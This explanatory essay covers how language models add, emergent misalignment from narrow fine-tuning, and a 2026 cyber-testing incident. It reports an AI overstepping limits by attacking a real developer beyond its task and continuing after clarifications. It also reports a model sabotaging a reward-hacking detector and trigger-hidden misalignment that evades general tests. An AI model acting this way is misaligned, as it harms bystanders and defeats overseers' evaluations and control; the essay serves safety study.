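Researchers can explain far less of a large language model than of a small network that only adds numbers. Arithmetic is one of the few abilities they have traced inside both, so they can use it to check whether fixed formulas also appear in models not trained specifically to add.

### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models, including GPT-J. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line along which numbers increase with four clocks like those in the modular addition networks. The clocks complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. To add two numbers, the model combines their clock positions and reads the sum from the result.

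To add 36 and 59, the clock with period 10 places the two numbers at 6 and 9 and their sum at 5. The clock with period 100 places the sum at 95. That clock could identify the answer by itself, but 94 and 96 are less than four degrees from 95 on it, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The clock with period 2 places 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95.

If all four clocks are weighted equally and answers are scored by the cosine of the angle, 95 scores 4 and its neighbours score about 1.1. The next-highest scores are 3.8, for 85 and 105, which differ from 95 only on the slowest clock. GPT-J's wrong answers were most often off by exactly 10, which is evidence for the mechanism, as the runners-up were in modular addition.

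A model could also add using only the straight line, as a slide rule adds lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use clocks because clocks are more accurate. Their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J's straight line is too noisy for accurate addition.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The component for the final digits was also active when the model completed journal citations, where adding the volume number to the journal's founding year gives the year of publication.

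That component resembles a lookup table for pairs of final digits. There are only 100 such pairs, compared with 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a small memorized table can contribute to thousands of sums that were not in the training data. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the final digits and carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

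The earlier paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. Enough of these neurons together usually produced the right answer, though none was reliable alone.

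These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it could also be part of the mechanism that reads a position on the period-10 clock. The dispute over group multiplication was also about how neurons work together rather than what each one does. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. None of the three accounts involves the model proposing a sum, checking it and trying another.

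### Longer numbers

Researchers tend to avoid longer numbers, so it is mostly unknown whether these circuits extend to them. A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work in using only numbers and answers that fit into one token, so that writing several tokens doesn't complicate the circuit. For arithmetic, the study could use only one of its three models, a version of Llama, because the other two split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

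These experiments don't test whether a model can handle carries that run the length of a long sum. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to account for the final digits before it writes anything, because a carry from those digits can change the leading ones. For example, 123,456 + 876,543 is 999,999, but 123,456 + 876,544 is 1,000,000.

All four clocks return to the same position after 100, so they can't distinguish 147 from 247, and the model has to get the hundreds from the noisy straight line or some other mechanism. It could reuse its circuit for short sums on each chunk of a longer sum and handle the carries separately, or write out intermediate steps, as transformers do to solve longer parity problems. The studies of single-token sums therefore support a general rule only within a limited range. If a model fails on longer sums, the most natural explanation is that it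 lacks the capability, since nothing in these circuits resembles a preference for wrong answers.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Some failures of language models look much more like the result of a bad goal. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case about 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

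The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for tyrants and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The rate depended on the questions, and was about 6% on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

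The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user wanted it for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version showed almost none of the broad misbehaviour. The effect therefore depends on what the examples imply about why the assistant is writing insecure code, not just on learning to write it.

Another control showed that this behaviour differs from ordinary compliance with harmful requests. A model trained to comply with such requests did so far more often than the model trained on insecure code, but it rarely gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

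Later researchers produced the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews this work, including models that Turner and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The misbehaviour may spread because training strengthens a general trait or persona that affects answers on many subjects. Other possible explanations are that training teaches a shortcut rule that also applies to unrelated questions, or that it gives the model a goal that its answers serve.

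### Evidence for a persona

The persona explanation has the most direct experimental support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of four models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. Reversing the change in a misaligned model returned its behaviour almost to normal.

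Vetter and colleagues also looked for the origin of these features in a million web documents from a collection used to train language models. The documents most closely linked to the features contained recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned to imitate villains before anyone fine-tuned them on bad examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad data raised its rate to as much as 45.4%, and larger additions had larger effects.

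The same experiments count against another explanation, that broad misbehaviour is a by-product of weight updates that happen to affect several behaviours. If this fully explained the misbehaviour, blocking the updates along these directions should have reduced it, but the rate stayed at 26.6% when the researchers did so. They also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, as one would expect if varied examples make it clearer that the assistant is bad in general and not only at a task such as giving medical advice.

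Soligo and colleagues, whose work *Knowingly Wrong* also reviews, argue that training doesn't find the narrower lesson because the broad solution is easier to learn. As with the networks whose training data left out a region of inputs, the examples fit more than one rule. A model that sees only bad medical advice has no examples showing that it should stay helpful on other subjects. Strengthening a persona it already has may also take less change than learning exactly where to apply one.

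### Where the persona explanation falls short

The misbehaviour varies by subject, whereas a uniform persona should affect every subject about equally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from *before* the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would receive bad answers. Questions that produced activations similar to those for the training prompts also tended to shift in similar ways. So the model's existing associations affect where the trait appears.

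Some models also seem to learn a shortcut rule that controls when the persona appears. Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present, and almost none without it. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data or fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards could hide misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data.

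There is less evidence for a learned goal. A model with a goal should choose different means in different situations to bring about the same outcome. A hostile answer to a single question doesn't show this, even if it describes a wish for power, because a model imitating a villain would write the same thing. Researchers can turn the behaviour up or down by editing directions in the model, but nobody has shown that these directions represent an outcome the model is trying to reach.

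### Misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) provides better evidence on goals because the model it studied carried out tasks instead of only answering questions. The study examined reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. For example, a model might make a program report that it has passed its tests when it hasn't.

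They first gave a model documents describing such loopholes, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that had these loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on misalignment tests unrelated to the loopholes. In one test, when asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

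After further training on ordinary chat examples, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks. A much simpler change, stating in the reinforcement learning prompt that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, was more effective. The model still learned to exploit them, but its broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower.

As in the experiment with the security class, the model learned the same behaviour, but changing what the behaviour appeared to mean largely prevented it from spreading. A persona explains this easily, because a model that cheats with permission is not acting like a cheat. A learned goal of getting reward explains it less well, since the loopholes earned the same reward with or without permission. The remedy may be weaker than it looks, though, because Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of permission can also leave misalignment that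 general tests miss but that still appears on prompts resembling the training data.

The sabotage looks goal-directed because a model pursuing reward would benefit if nobody could detect its cheating, but a model imitating an untrustworthy programmer might also damage the tool. Researchers could ask the model to build various tools and compare how often it sabotages the ones that threaten its reward and the ones that don't. The rates should differ if the model is pursuing reward and be similar if it has a general tendency to sabotage.

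### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful, unauthorized actions against a software developer while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing its hacking ability. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, which had no connection to the developer. The model did not succeed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, that the usual safeguards were off, and that the model took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs.

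During the incident, the model described the developer as a character invented for the exercise. AISI's first report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, left it unclear how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. If the model had simply misunderstood the situation, correct information should have changed its behaviour.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before a harmful step and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary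 for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it did with fewer. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so not all of these runs ended in a completed harmful act.

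A lack of information can't explain this result, because the model had the information and could use it to answer questions correctly. But in the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the developer after every turn, and the further the model got, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated. Nothing it had found supported that change. So carrying out the attack may have partly caused the mistaken belief, rather than the other way around.

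The model's reasons for the belief were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In 83% of its answers about whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 treated a mention of AI coding tools in the developer's profile as a sign that the developer was fake, although many real programmers use such tools. In 12% of them, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

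The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training may have favoured conclusions that allow a task to continue. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already attributed such incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The model's answer to a direct question shows what it can work out when asked, but not which considerations affect its actions during a long task, so the answer doesn't establish that the model knowingly harmed someone. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, describes a different method of addition from the one it uses. The size of the gap between answers and actions also depends on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was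 real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### A goal or a habit of persistence

The replay makes it unlikely that the model attacked because it wanted to harm the developer. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, but the instruction should have had little effect on a model that valued the harm itself.

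The evidence fits both a goal of completing the task and a habit of persistence. In some of AISI's original tests, the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. A planner determined to get the data would do this, but so would a model that training had taught to keep trying whenever an approach failed, without comparing outcomes internally.

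The replay changed what the model was told about its victim, but not the value of finishing the task. Psychologists' experiments for separating goals from habits suggest a further test. Researchers could add to the summary that someone had already retrieved the data or that the exercise was over. A model pursuing the data should then stop, while one acting from habit might continue. However, a model might also stop because it takes the message as an instruction.

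Unlike most of the game-playing agents that misgeneralized, Mythos 5 was pursuing the outcome it had been given, but a limit on how to reach that outcome didn't carry over to the new situation. More accurate information about the victim didn't restore the limit, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure.

### The belief that it was a test

A model's beliefs about testing could have affected the results in opposite directions. It may be more likely to attack if it believes its victim is simulated, since attacking would then seem harmless, but it may behave unusually well if it suspects researchers are testing its alignment.

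Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in 100 other simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model took the final harmful step and what it gave as its main reason when it didn't:

| Model | Took the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
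| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so its score may reflect limited ability, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might do harm. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably also too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on text length before the limit on turns.

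The belief that everything was simulated complicates the result most for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 did this in fewer than 10% of runs, and it described the internet services it was using as real more often than as simulated. If its written reasoning reflects what it believed, a belief that nothing was real probably doesn't explain most of Mythos 5's attacks.

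Mythos 5 also raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, though when asked afterwards it identified alignment as at least part of the test's purpose 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they detected a test.

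AISI's caution is reasonable, because both explanations predict good behaviour in these scenarios. Their predictions differ on tasks that a model doesn't recognize as tests. Better training should still reduce harmful actions there, while an improvement that depended on recognizing the test would disappear.
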